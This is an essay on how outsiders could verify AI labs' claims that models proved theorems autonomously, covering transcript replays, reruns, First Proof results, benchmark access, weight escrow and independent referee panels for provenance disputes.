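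An inspector with access to the weights can use fewer resources by replaying the transcript with the same seed. When Karvonen and colleagues did this with public models, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The check reliably detected within 300 tokens when the model's weights had been rounded to four bits, and it detected a wrong seed after a few hundred tokens. It should also detect a long passage written by a human, although they did not test this, and a one-line hint might be too short to detect.

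The inspector should not rely on fingerprints of the model's internal activity instead, because they show that the model processed a lemma but not whether it wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues found that these fingerprints can reveal a four-bit model after only two tokens. But a laboratory could feed a human-written lemma through the real model and record valid fingerprints for it.

Replaying a transcript also costs less than generating it, because a model reads text about three to five times as fast as it writes. OpenAI estimates that an effort like the Navier–Stokes run would cost $15 million. If cost is proportional to computing time, replaying the whole transcript would cost about $3 million to $5 million, and replaying a random thousandth of it would cost a few thousand dollars. The small sample would expose a laboratory that had replaced much of the transcript, but it would have only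 a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any particular message.

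## Rerunning the model: access to unreleased systems

Replaying a transcript shows whether a model wrote the recorded text. In a rerun, the same model snapshot attempts the same task again. If it finds a proof without help, the laboratory's claim that the model worked autonomously is at least possible. But someone may still have given the model the key idea in the original run, even if it could have found that idea alone.

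A rerun's result also depends on the prompts. If OpenAI repeated its Navier–Stokes effort with every original prompt, including those staff wrote partway through, success would show only that the model could reach the proof with that help. Starting from the bare problem statement would test whether it needed that help. Suppose the snapshot succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with the later prompts and in 1 of 10 without them. If the later prompts made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large or larger in their favour only about 3 times in 1,000.

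Anyone repeating the work needs the procedure as well as the weights. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI did not explain whether its October proofs were produced in a single pass or in rounds of writing and checking. OpenAI has said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but one agent can still revise a proof many times.

### Why the same prompt leads to a different run

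Fixing the seed removes the randomness in how a model picks its tokens, but small rounding differences between runs remain. Chips add up long lists of numbers when they run a model, in an order that can vary with the server's load, and the order can change the rounded result. In a common 32-bit number format, for example, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because the format rounds 99,999,999 to 100,000,000.

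This matters less in a replay, where the inspector feeds the recorded text back in after every token. In a rerun, nothing brings the model back to the original text once a token differs. Karvonen and colleagues found a match rate of roughly 98% in replays. Even at that rate, a rerun would match the first 500 tokens in a row only about 4 times in 100,000. Engineers can write slower software that always adds numbers in the same order, but with thousands of agents, the timing of their messages would also vary. Checking how often the snapshot proves the theorem is therefore more realistic than expecting the same transcript.

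A model can be rerun only if its snapshot still exists. OpenAI changed versions during the Navier–Stokes run, and for First Proof in February it prompted "versions of the model along training", as quoted in the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. A faithful rerun would need every version used and the time of each change. Storing the versions is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Someone must also keep the harness, the cached web pages and the software that ran the weights.

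Once a proof is public, later snapshots may have learned it in training, and an agent with web access can look it up. An older snapshot running offline avoids both problems, but the people writing its prompts now know the answer. Even the prompt "find a counterexample" may contain information that the model's developers didn't have during the original run.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes precautions of this kind. Its research team tried a harness called Ansatz on ten First Proof problems whose solutions were already public. They ran it offline and removed the contributors' notes from the input so it could not see the intended answers. But a second language model graded the results by comparing their conclusions with the published ones. It did not review the proofs, so a correct answer with a faulty proof could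 pass.

The largest runs are also expensive. Willison calculated the cost of the whole September effort using GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million, though the internal model may cost more or less per token to run.

A partial rerun with 1% of the tokens, costing about $65,000, could still be useful. Outsiders could watch the agents' first steps and count how often the agents try an external force without a suggestion from staff. That would test Buckmaster's view that nobody gets to the forced approach in a few days from the problem statement alone.

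### What failed reruns rule out

Suppose each run independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failed reruns | Highest success rate not ruled out | Cost at $6.5 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $6.5 million |
| 3 | 63% | $19.5 million |
| 10 | 26% | $65 million |
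| 30 | 9.5% | $195 million |
| 100 | 3% | $650 million |

A successful rerun is much more informative than a failed one. If the first rerun succeeds, it rules out success rates below 5% at the same confidence and shows that the snapshot can produce the proof, provided that nobody has leaked the answer.

How much failed reruns count against a laboratory depends on the success rate it claimed. Ten failures would be unsurprising if the laboratory reported one success in 100 attempts, since a model with a 1% success rate fails ten times in a row about 90% of the time. If the laboratory said that the model succeeds half the time, the chance of ten straight failures would be only 1 in 1,024. The laboratory should therefore state the success rate it expects before the reruns start.

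Even honest results will often fail to repeat when a laboratory publishes only its successes. If the model has probability pᵢ of solving problem i in one run, the expected number of successes is Σpᵢ, and the expected number of problems it solves both times is Σpᵢ². The share of successes that repeat should therefore be about

Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ.

For its October release, OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published 372 results. If the model had the same 9.3% chance of solving every problem, a rerun on those 372 would reproduce only about 35 results. If it always solved those problems and never the others, a rerun would reproduce all 372. The published count is consistent with both of these very different models.

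Outsiders could distinguish them at a reasonable price by rerunning the model. At the $100 to $1,000 per result that Leech and colleagues estimate, rerunning 30 results chosen at random would cost about $3,000 to $30,000. Rerunning all 372 would cost about $37,000 to $372,000, still far less than one Navier–Stokes run. OpenAI would have to supply the original model snapshot and keep it offline.

### First Proof's second round

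In its second round, First Proof tested models on new problems instead of repeating earlier proofs, and this time the organizers ran everything themselves. Terence Tao calls the project an independent assessment on "genuinely novel mathematics" in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026).

According to *First Proof Second Batch*, contributors supplied problems from their own research with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They also wrote a statement in advance about each proof's novelty, strategy and difficulty. They agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. In the April trials, which had a 30-minute limit, no model solved any of the ten problems the organizers eventually chose. The organizers discarded two candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a reference that led quickly to the answer.

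The tests ran from 28 May to 1 June. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no further interaction. For each run, the organizers rented a fresh server, copied the harness and the problems onto it, collected the answers and logs, and then shut it down. Only the operator could connect to the server during a run.

The organizers therefore rated autonomy as "near-guaranteed". They presumably included "near" because the models still ran on the companies' machines. The risk was small, since a company would have had to recognize the requests and interfere with them within a few days. Readers can also check the prompts. OpenAI supplied one prompt for all ten problems, which asked for a rigorous proof and urged the model to work very hard but contained no hint about any particular problem.

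The systems returned 39 solutions, because one harness had a technical fault on Problem 6. Thirty referees met at Harvard in early June and graded the solutions under random animal names. Two or three referees graded each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A solution with a mathematical error passed only if the referees were so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction.

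Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. One system solved Problem 5, on a random version of the heat equation, with a novel approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry.

| System | Main model | Result | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | First, with 6 or 7 solved | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
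| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | Second | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | Third, with 4 or 5 solved | $117 | 5.8 hours |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fourth | $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives the ranking. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the ranges and explains that some answers were borderline passes. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT alone and solved perhaps two more problems. Its failed attempt at Problem 4 cost $951.

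Each system was run only once, so nobody can tell how much luck affected the scores. If the problems are treated as a random sample, a score of 6 out of 10 is compatible at 95% confidence with a long-run success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. The Momus team also found signs that timeouts or similar errors had corrupted at least four calls to its model, which adds to the uncertainty. The published code makes further runs possible, but the solutions have been public since 10 June and could influence the results.

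The organizers admitted only models that anyone could use, and they required permission to publish the harness code and logs. Moskowitz reports that they turned down offers to test internal models. Lauren Williams explained that they needed to test publicly available systems to do a public service. This rule excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own informal AI tests, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the three big laboratories' internal models included, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

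The rule makes sense for a project meant to inform mathematicians about tools they can use, but it excludes the systems whose results are hardest to check. The organizers' method would work for an unreleased model if its developer gave them a connection to it, but they would need some evidence of which snapshot produced the answers.

### The third round

Unreleased models did not enter the third round either. The rules in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) again called for open-source harnesses that use publicly available models, so OpenAI entered GPT-6 Astra instead of the internal model that had proved the Navier–Stokes theorem a month earlier. Anthropic took part this time, with a harness called Siege.

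The organizers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, again with 24 hours for each and no human input. This time they accepted problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. An unanswered problem scored zero, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer.

| System | Models used | Correct answers out of 10 |
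|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. Siege declined to answer five of them and got three of the other five right. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but scored lower than that model did alone. A single run is not enough to tell whether MerLean's harness made the model worse, but a rerun with a different harness may not reproduce a laboratory's result.

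Costs had fallen since June, from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model and from $3,186 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil. First Proof (2026) reports that Humanize, the only system built on a model whose weights anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and that all of its solutions contained major errors. Such a model would be the easiest to rerun years later, because outsiders can keep the exact weights. The fourth round, due in the first half of January 2027, will test open-weight models separately from the leading closed ones.

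### Claude Fable and OpenAI's ten results

A few days after OpenAI released its ten results in August, Levent Alpöge said that Anthropic's public model Claude Fable had reproduced roughly half of them within 24 hours. He said it worked fully autonomously, with a generic prompt and no internet access. eWeek reports this from an essay by Gary Marcus and notes that it weakens the idea that OpenAI's model had crossed a threshold no other model had reached.

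The statement is plausible. Zhou had disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, one of the ten, with GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI's announcement, although Zhou guided the model. Contamination through training is also unlikely, at least from OpenAI's own proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom mention in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Alpöge credited Claude Fable 5 with another discovery on 19 July. If Alpöge used the same snapshot in August, it could not have trained on proofs that OpenAI published on 1 August.

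But Alpöge works for Anthropic, and "roughly half" leaves much open. A fair comparison would need:

- the exact statement given to Claude for each problem, and whether it revealed which way the answer went
- the number of attempts and the cost, for failures as well as successes
- the snapshot, the transcripts and the finished proofs
- a rule for what counts as reproducing a result, especially where OpenAI improved a numerical bound

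A fair comparison of two models would also need a neutral choice of problems. Suppose two equally good models each have an independent 50% chance of solving each of 20 problems. The first solves ten, and its developer announces them. On average, the second will reproduce five of those ten and solve five of the others. So a model that reproduces half of a rival's published successes may be equally strong. But knowing that a problem has a solution helps the second model's developer decide where to spend its money.

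eWeek suggests a set of open problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted. Adamczewski and Bloom have built something close to this. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems then open on his Erdős website for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, inside a published harness, for at most $300 a problem. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, which is two problems, and the others scored zero. They say that this design addresses hidden failures, costs and human guidance, but not contamination from existing papers. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) draws its problems at random from conjectures in recent papers, which makes both cherry-picking and contamination less likely.

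Comparing two harnesses is easier for a laboratory that controls both. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) covers the Google DeepMind work that solved nine Erdős problems, and it also reports results for a basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean. The basic agent reproduced the nine solutions but cost more on the hardest problems. The elaborate harness therefore mainly saved money, which readers could not have learned from the nine proofs alone.

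### Who holds the test problems

FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, shows why it matters who controls the problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed at the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 it became clear that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership earlier, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open with contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

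No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not check. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI said at the time that he believed the score was legitimate, but that the group could not vouch for it until it finished its own evaluation. Epoch AI also planned to set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model scored much lower on those problems than on the rest, that would suggest it had been trained on the answers.

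When o3 became public in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and measured about 10%. This did not prove OpenAI's December figure false, because OpenAI had used more computing power, the set of problems had changed, and the released model was not the one tested in December. If a laboratory answers doubts about an unreleased model by later releasing a similar one, the same uncertainty remains.

Epoch AI now runs models on its own standard harness. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, run on this harness, scored 87% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers and 88% on the revised hardest tier. Using the same harness makes scores from different companies easier to compare, but it does not remove any advantage from having seen the problems. The Erdős benchmark avoids that concern because its problems were open when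 Bloom chose them, so nobody had an answer key to share.

### Four forms of access

| Form of access | What outsiders can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised use | Whether the model succeeds while they watch | The laboratory controls the machines and may see the problems |
| Escrowed snapshot | Whether the original version can find the original proof | Running it later requires the old software and suitable chips |
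| Fresh problems held by an evaluator | Whether the model can solve comparable problems alone | It does not test the announced theorem |
| Release after a delay | Almost anything, by anyone with the money | The released model may differ from the original and may have learned the proof |

In supervised use, outsiders choose the prompts and watch the run, either at the laboratory or through a private connection. They need to know which model is answering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in which safety filters screened each prompt, and the system refused some and sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Professional testers could not readily tell which model had replied. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every task. A failed mathematics rerun under such conditions might provide no evidence about the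 model that supposedly found the proof. Some testers also withheld their private problems because of Anthropic's data retention policy.

A laboratory could guard against replaced snapshots by placing the original in escrow. Soon after the run, it would deposit an encrypted copy of the weights, harness, settings and cached web pages with an outside body, and publish a hash of each. The encryption key K could be split so that neither side could decrypt the copy alone. The outside body would hold a random string B, as long as K, and the laboratory would hold A = K ⊕ B, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Neither string alone reveals anything about K, but combining them recovers it, since A ⊕ B = K.

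The hashes would prevent the laboratory from later substituting a model that had learned the proof. The weights may be worth billions of dollars, and the split key would limit the damage if someone stole the deposit. The rerun would probably still happen on the laboratory's own chips, so inspectors would have to confirm that those chips had loaded the deposited weights. No AI company is known to have made such a deposit for a mathematical result.

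Fresh problems require the least trust in the laboratory, since it cannot prepare for problems it has never seen. They work well for claims about ordinary research lemmas, because many mathematicians have unpublished proofs to offer. They work badly for a claim like the Navier–Stokes one, because nobody has a stock of unpublished solutions to problems that hard. Testing the model on lemmas would not settle such a claim, since a model could solve nine out of ten and still be unable to solve a Millennium problem, or could fail to solve some within 24 hours despite having once solved a Millennium problem with 10,000 agents.

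If a company releases a model after a delay, outsiders can test it without a special arrangement, and many people can share the cost. OpenAI said in October that it was working to responsibly release the model behind its new results, but it gave no date. To make the released version useful for reruns, OpenAI could state how it differs from the snapshots that found the proofs and whether it was trained on any of those proofs. If it was, outsiders would have to test it on new problems instead of the published theorems.

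## Independent referees and how disputes could be settled

Outsiders who supervise a rerun or read a private log need access to the laboratory's systems, and the public needs a reason to believe their report. Journal referees are a few specialists, usually unpaid and anonymous, who advise an editor on whether a theorem is correct, new and interesting. They don't normally investigate how the proof was produced, which a referee of provenance has to do.

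An independent referee would inspect the logs and question staff about things that no computer recorded, such as a rumour someone heard at a conference. Staff should answer separately, before they see the logs, so that the referee can compare their accounts. The referee might also have to test the model, and would see trade secrets during the work. Because the finding could damage a career or a company, both sides need a chance to answer it. Few people have all the necessary skills, so a panel might include a specialist in the theorem's field, an engineer who can read harness logs, and someone experienced in interviewing witnesses.

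No outside panel is known to have done all of this for an AI-generated proof, though outsiders have done parts of it.

### What the Olympiad graders certified

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an unreleased model had solved five of them, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

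The International Mathematical Olympiad's official coordinators graded Google's answers by the same criteria as the students'. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. OpenAI arranged for three former IMO medallists to mark its proofs independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that the graders reached "unanimous consensus". It also reports that OpenAI had declined the Olympiad's invitation to a version of the contest that did not use natural language.

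Google did not choose the coordinators, so official grading is better evidence of the score, though not of how the model worked. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, quotes Dolinar as saying that the organization "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing, any human involvement, and whether the results could be reproduced. Google's announcement ends with a similar warning.

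The warning mattered because Google had given its model a collection of worked solutions and added "general hints and tips" on IMO problems to its instructions. The coordinators could not have learned this from the answers, and readers know it only because Google disclosed it. Riehl also points out that such models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which no student can do.

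In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader objects even to the words "officially graded", calling them "misrepresentations at best" because consulting a few individual graders is different from submitting answers through channels that all the officials endorse. The post names no company, and Dolinar's confirmation gives Google's score more support than this objection suggests. The grader also describes employees of an AI company bringing laptops to the dinner after the closing ceremony and asking graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Someone who agrees to that can check a proof but has little chance to ask how the model was run. The grader wants an arbiter from outside the companies to set and publish the conditions for such tests.

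### The companion paper on unit distances

OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May 2026 and called it the first prominent open problem that AI had "solved autonomously". Nine mathematicians checked the proof and rewrote it in a simpler and somewhat more general form in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The model had used several prime numbers in its construction, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed that one was enough. Their rewrite is strong evidence that the proof is correct, since it is hard to simplify a proof this way without understanding it.

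The nine had much less evidence about the proof's history. According to a footnote, the model first generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then used Codex to improve the exposition. The paper includes no prompt or log, so the nine presumably relied on OpenAI's account. "One shot" could mean a single prompt, a single run, or one successful run among many. OpenAI (2026) says it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and, after verifying the proof, measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing. That was a sensible test, but OpenAI ran it without an outside referee.

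Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, writes that AI solved the problem "with no human intervention" after the model was trained and given the problem. He heard about the result from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on a video call, and he says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. His opinion of the result's importance is valuable, but his remark about human intervention is not independent evidence that the model worked autonomously.

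Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that most of it was a search for a counterexample, although experts widely believed the conjecture. He took this as a sign of good intuition or of a preference for constructions. But a prompt that asked for a counterexample would have had the same effect, and the paper doesn't reproduce the prompt. The nine also don't say whether they read the original reasoning. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the public received only a "rewritten summary" of it.

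Gowers describes an idea from his research group that could help a referee search for hints. It measures a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take up k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t,

because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possible sequences. For the unit-distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample, and he would count it as more than one bit because so few people expected the conjecture to be false. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, is to try number fields (extensions of the rational numbers) of increasing degree while working with prime ideals of bounded size. A referee could ask a specialist to write such a list before anyone opens the log, then look for the first appearance of each hint. Writing the list first would prevent the specialist from deciding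 afterwards that an awkward prompt had been unimportant.

OpenAI's choice of reviewers made sense for checking the proof. Daniel Litt writes that two OpenAI researchers asked him to check it because he was familiar with this kind of number theory. The paper's acknowledgements list research grants and fellowships but no payment from OpenAI. The reviewers were also free to criticize. Melanie Matchett Wood complains that the model's paper does not properly cite closely related work, and warns that readers can learn nothing from one success about the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

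Victor Wang thinks that the checking went fairly smoothly because the argument fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Volunteers to read the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes work would be even harder to find.

### Who could act as referee

**Journals** can refuse a paper unless the company hands over its prompts and logs, and they can correct or retract it later. But a company that publishes on its own website doesn't need a journal. Journals can also be slow. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* notes that the methods behind Google DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad results took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Editors would also have to ask referees a new question, about how much help the model had. Gowers writes that if a person had submitted the unit-distance paper to the *Annals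 of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and he had been asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. He was judging the mathematics, and his opinion would be the same if someone had given the model a decisive hint.

**Learned societies** can set norms, condemn bad practice and recommend experts. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), issued two days after OpenAI released its proof, observes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models "working together". Finding out what each did would take an investigation, and a society has no right to a company's records. Its committees may not be set up for such work either. The American Mathematical Society's *Advisory Group on Artificial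 Intelligence and the Mathematical Community*, for example, is an ad hoc committee that can work by email or videoconference.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, has rules for dividing credit. It considers a solution only after it has appeared in a recognized outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Its advisers can then recommend that several people share a prize, or that the institute recognize earlier work the solution depends on. They could therefore assess what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof. But the rules don't entitle the institute to a company's logs, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Because of the two-year wait, no decision could come before September 2028. By then, staff may have forgotten details and systems may have deleted records.

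**University misconduct offices** can demand records from their own researchers and impose penalties. New York University could investigate Buckmaster, for example, but it has no power over OpenAI or Anthropic. No such office could issue a binding ruling on Stephen Miller's misconduct complaint about one of OpenAI's August papers. Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American (2026) that OpenAI should meet the same academic standards as everyone else because it now takes part in high-level research, but no institution can yet make it do so.

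**Evaluation institutes** such as Epoch AI have staff who can run models and keep test problems secret. But they often depend on the laboratories for access, and sometimes for money. When Epoch AI belatedly disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, critics used the words "manipulative and disgraceful", quoted in a Fortune newsletter headline (Meyer, 2025). These institutes also specialize in measuring what models can do, which requires different skills from investigating what a laboratory's staff did.

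AGMAI, the advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, comes closest to a panel that both mathematicians and companies might accept. According to AGMAI, OpenAI approached some of its members about an external advisory board, but they created an independent group instead, with the company's agreement, and invited others to join. Its nine members are unpaid. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that only the members take part in the group's conversations, that the institute provides technical and legal support, and that the members have signed nothing that limits their public statements apart from confidentiality requirements.

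Hairer also describes the group's role as purely advisory and says that laboratories can ignore it. On 29 September 2026 AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers could not use. A week later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused the company of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". That is a little harsh, since AGMAI had also asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible, and OpenAI's model had solved more than 100 of the problems before the request. Still, AGMAI could not have stopped the tests, and advising a company on how to release results does not give it the right to inspect how the company obtained them.

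A joint panel could combine some of these strengths. A learned society could appoint it, an evaluation institute could supply the engineers and secure machines, and a journal could publish its finding. The panel would still need a contract with the laboratory that gives it the right to inspect.

### Conditions of independence

A laboratory that chooses its own referee can pick someone sympathetic, even without meaning to. To keep either side from choosing the panel, a learned society could publish a list of nine willing people before any dispute arises. Each side could strike up to three people it trusted least, and a public random draw could select three from those left.

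Unpaid referees don't depend on either side for money, but few people can spend months on unpaid work. A paid panel could remain independent if its fee did not depend on the finding and both sides deposited the money with a third party at the start. The fee could be small compared with the cost of a big run. One per cent of OpenAI's $15 million estimate for an effort like the Navier–Stokes one is $150,000, which could pay three people for about three months.

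Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. Buckmaster knew of almost no one else working on the forced approach, so the best-qualified specialists may be friends, co-authors or rivals of the people in the dispute. Excluding them all could leave nobody able to judge the mathematics. A panel could instead ask them to answer limited questions in writing and publish their connections with each side. Gowers and Wood, for instance, belong to AGMAI and wrote parts of the unit-distance companion paper. They could still judge most disputes, but they should not lead an inquiry into the history of that proof.

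The panel also needs the right to publish its finding without the laboratory's permission. A secrecy clause like the one in Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI could let the laboratory suppress an unwelcome finding. A laboratory can reasonably ask the panel to protect its secrets, but the panel should decide what to withhold.

None of this helps if the panel sees only what the laboratory has selected. The panel needs the original logs, including those from failed runs, and must be able to choose which parts to read.

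### How an inquiry could work

The Navier–Stokes dispute is a useful example because both sides hold relevant evidence and OpenAI has already offered to show its prompts to Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI could make the same offer to a panel.

The panel and both sides would first agree on questions the panel could answer from records. "Did OpenAI steal the proof?" combines several accusations, so it would be better to ask whether any prompt before 5 September contained a mathematical idea from outside the company, and whether the training data included the pair's Codex sessions. They could also ask whether the two proofs share a step that appears in no earlier publication. Each answer would be useful even if the panel could not answer the other questions.

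Both sides should preserve their records at once, before they finish negotiating the questions. OpenAI would turn off automatic deletion for its prompts, logs, staff messages and model snapshots. Buckmaster and Alpöge would do the same for their drafts, account settings and correspondence. Bubeck says the pair admitted to using internal Anthropic models on Euler, so Anthropic may also hold evidence and would have to agree to preserve it. Each party would also publish a hash of its records.

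The panel would then inspect the records on laboratory-controlled machines, without taking copies. It would compare the list of human inputs with the serving system's log, then interview the staff. Neither company would see the other's secrets, because the panel would pass questions between them.

A specialist would compare the proofs with the pair's dated drafts. Because both groups built on papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the specialist should also measure how closely each proof resembles those papers. Otherwise, the specialist could easily mistake similarities that come from a shared source for copying. Labels such as "proof A" and "proof B" would hide the proofs' origins less effectively than they did for First Proof's referees, because specialists have probably already read the published proofs.

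The parties also need to agree on a standard of proof. "More likely than not", the usual standard in civil courts, would suit a question about which group had an idea first. A finding that a named person deliberately used a stolen draft should require stronger evidence because a mistake would do more harm. For each claim, the panel could report that the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined.

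The panel would send its draft finding to both sides, who would have perhaps two weeks to correct facts, object to the reasoning or ask the panel to protect a secret. The panel would then publish the finding with both sides' replies and a list of the records it had seen and those it had asked for but not received.

A company can refuse to take part. One commenter on *A Modest Proposal* argues that mathematicians have no leverage, since even a complete academic boycott would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic relatively little. Another replies that customers may hesitate to share their ideas with a company that might compete with them. Courts can compel disclosure, but a lawsuit needs a legal claim, and the law generally doesn't let anyone own a mathematical idea. The best time to obtain consent is before a dispute, when a company doesn't yet know whether its records will help or embarrass it. Companies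 could promise to accept an inquiry whenever they make an autonomy claim, and outsiders could give less weight to claims made without that promise.

### When the logs are missing

Disputes over priority are much older than AI. In a comment on the same post, the mathematician Peter Shor recalls someone who mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university. Soon afterwards, that researcher posted a paper with a similar result, and the first person could do little to set the record straight.

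OpenAI's entry in the first round of First Proof would be a good test of the procedure, because its researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. If a rival accused an OpenAI employee of supplying the main idea for the sixth problem, the panel could look for copies of the transcripts outside the researchers' control, such as entries in the serving system's log or messages between colleagues. It could also question the staff separately and ask for reruns on the saved snapshots, although a rerun can't show what anyone typed in February.

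If no other records survived, the panel would have to report that both the accusation and any claim that no person had contributed mathematics were undetermined. OpenAI had claimed only "limited human supervision", so this finding would do little to weaken its claim. Google DeepMind claimed "absolutely no human intervention" in generating its solutions. If it had lost its files, it would have had to withdraw that phrase or describe it as unconfirmed.

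This suggests that the burden of proof should fall on whoever makes a claim, whether that is a laboratory advertising a model's autonomy or someone alleging theft.

| What the panel finds | "No person gave the model any mathematics" | "Staff put a stolen idea in the prompts" |
|---|---|---|
| A complete log without hints | Supported | Contradicted |
| A human hint of unknown origin | Contradicted | Undetermined |
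| No log, and no sign of deliberate deletion | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Staff deleted the log after the complaint | Not supported | Some evidence in favour |

There is a good case for going further and putting the whole burden of proof on whoever controls the evidence. Only the laboratory can keep the log, and keeping it costs little compared with the run. If a missing log left a laboratory no worse off than a clean one, a laboratory with something to hide would have a reason to delete its log.

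The objection is that a competitor could make a vague complaint and force a laboratory to open its systems or lose the dispute. Laboratories also lose logs by accident, and researchers may have finished a run before anyone expected them to keep a log. Existing legal rules make some allowance for records that are missing for innocent reasons. US rules on federally funded health research treat deliberate destruction of records after an allegation as evidence of misconduct. In US federal civil cases, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side.

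How much a missing log should count depends on how often honest laboratories lose theirs. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a hint after learning that the log is missing = earlier odds × P(missing | hint) / P(missing | no hint).

As an invented example, suppose the other evidence gives a 25% chance that staff supplied a hint, or odds of 1 to 3, and that logs are missing in 60% of cases with a hint and 20% of cases without one. A missing log is then three times as likely with a hint as without, so it raises the odds to 1 to 1, a chance of 50%. If good record-keeping became normal and logs were missing in only 2% of cases without a hint, with the 60% unchanged, the ratio would be 30 and the chance would rise to about 91%. The same missing log could therefore reasonably be stronger evidence of a hint after laboratories have agreed to keep such records than it was in February 2026.

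A threshold for complaints would prevent most of the abuse. A laboratory could be required to open its logs only after the complainant produces a dated draft and identifies a step that appears in both that draft and the laboratory's proof, but in no earlier publication. Andreas Thom could try to meet that test with his saved chats. If he succeeded, OpenAI would have to produce the records behind its denial, and Thom would have to let the panel read the rest of his conversations.

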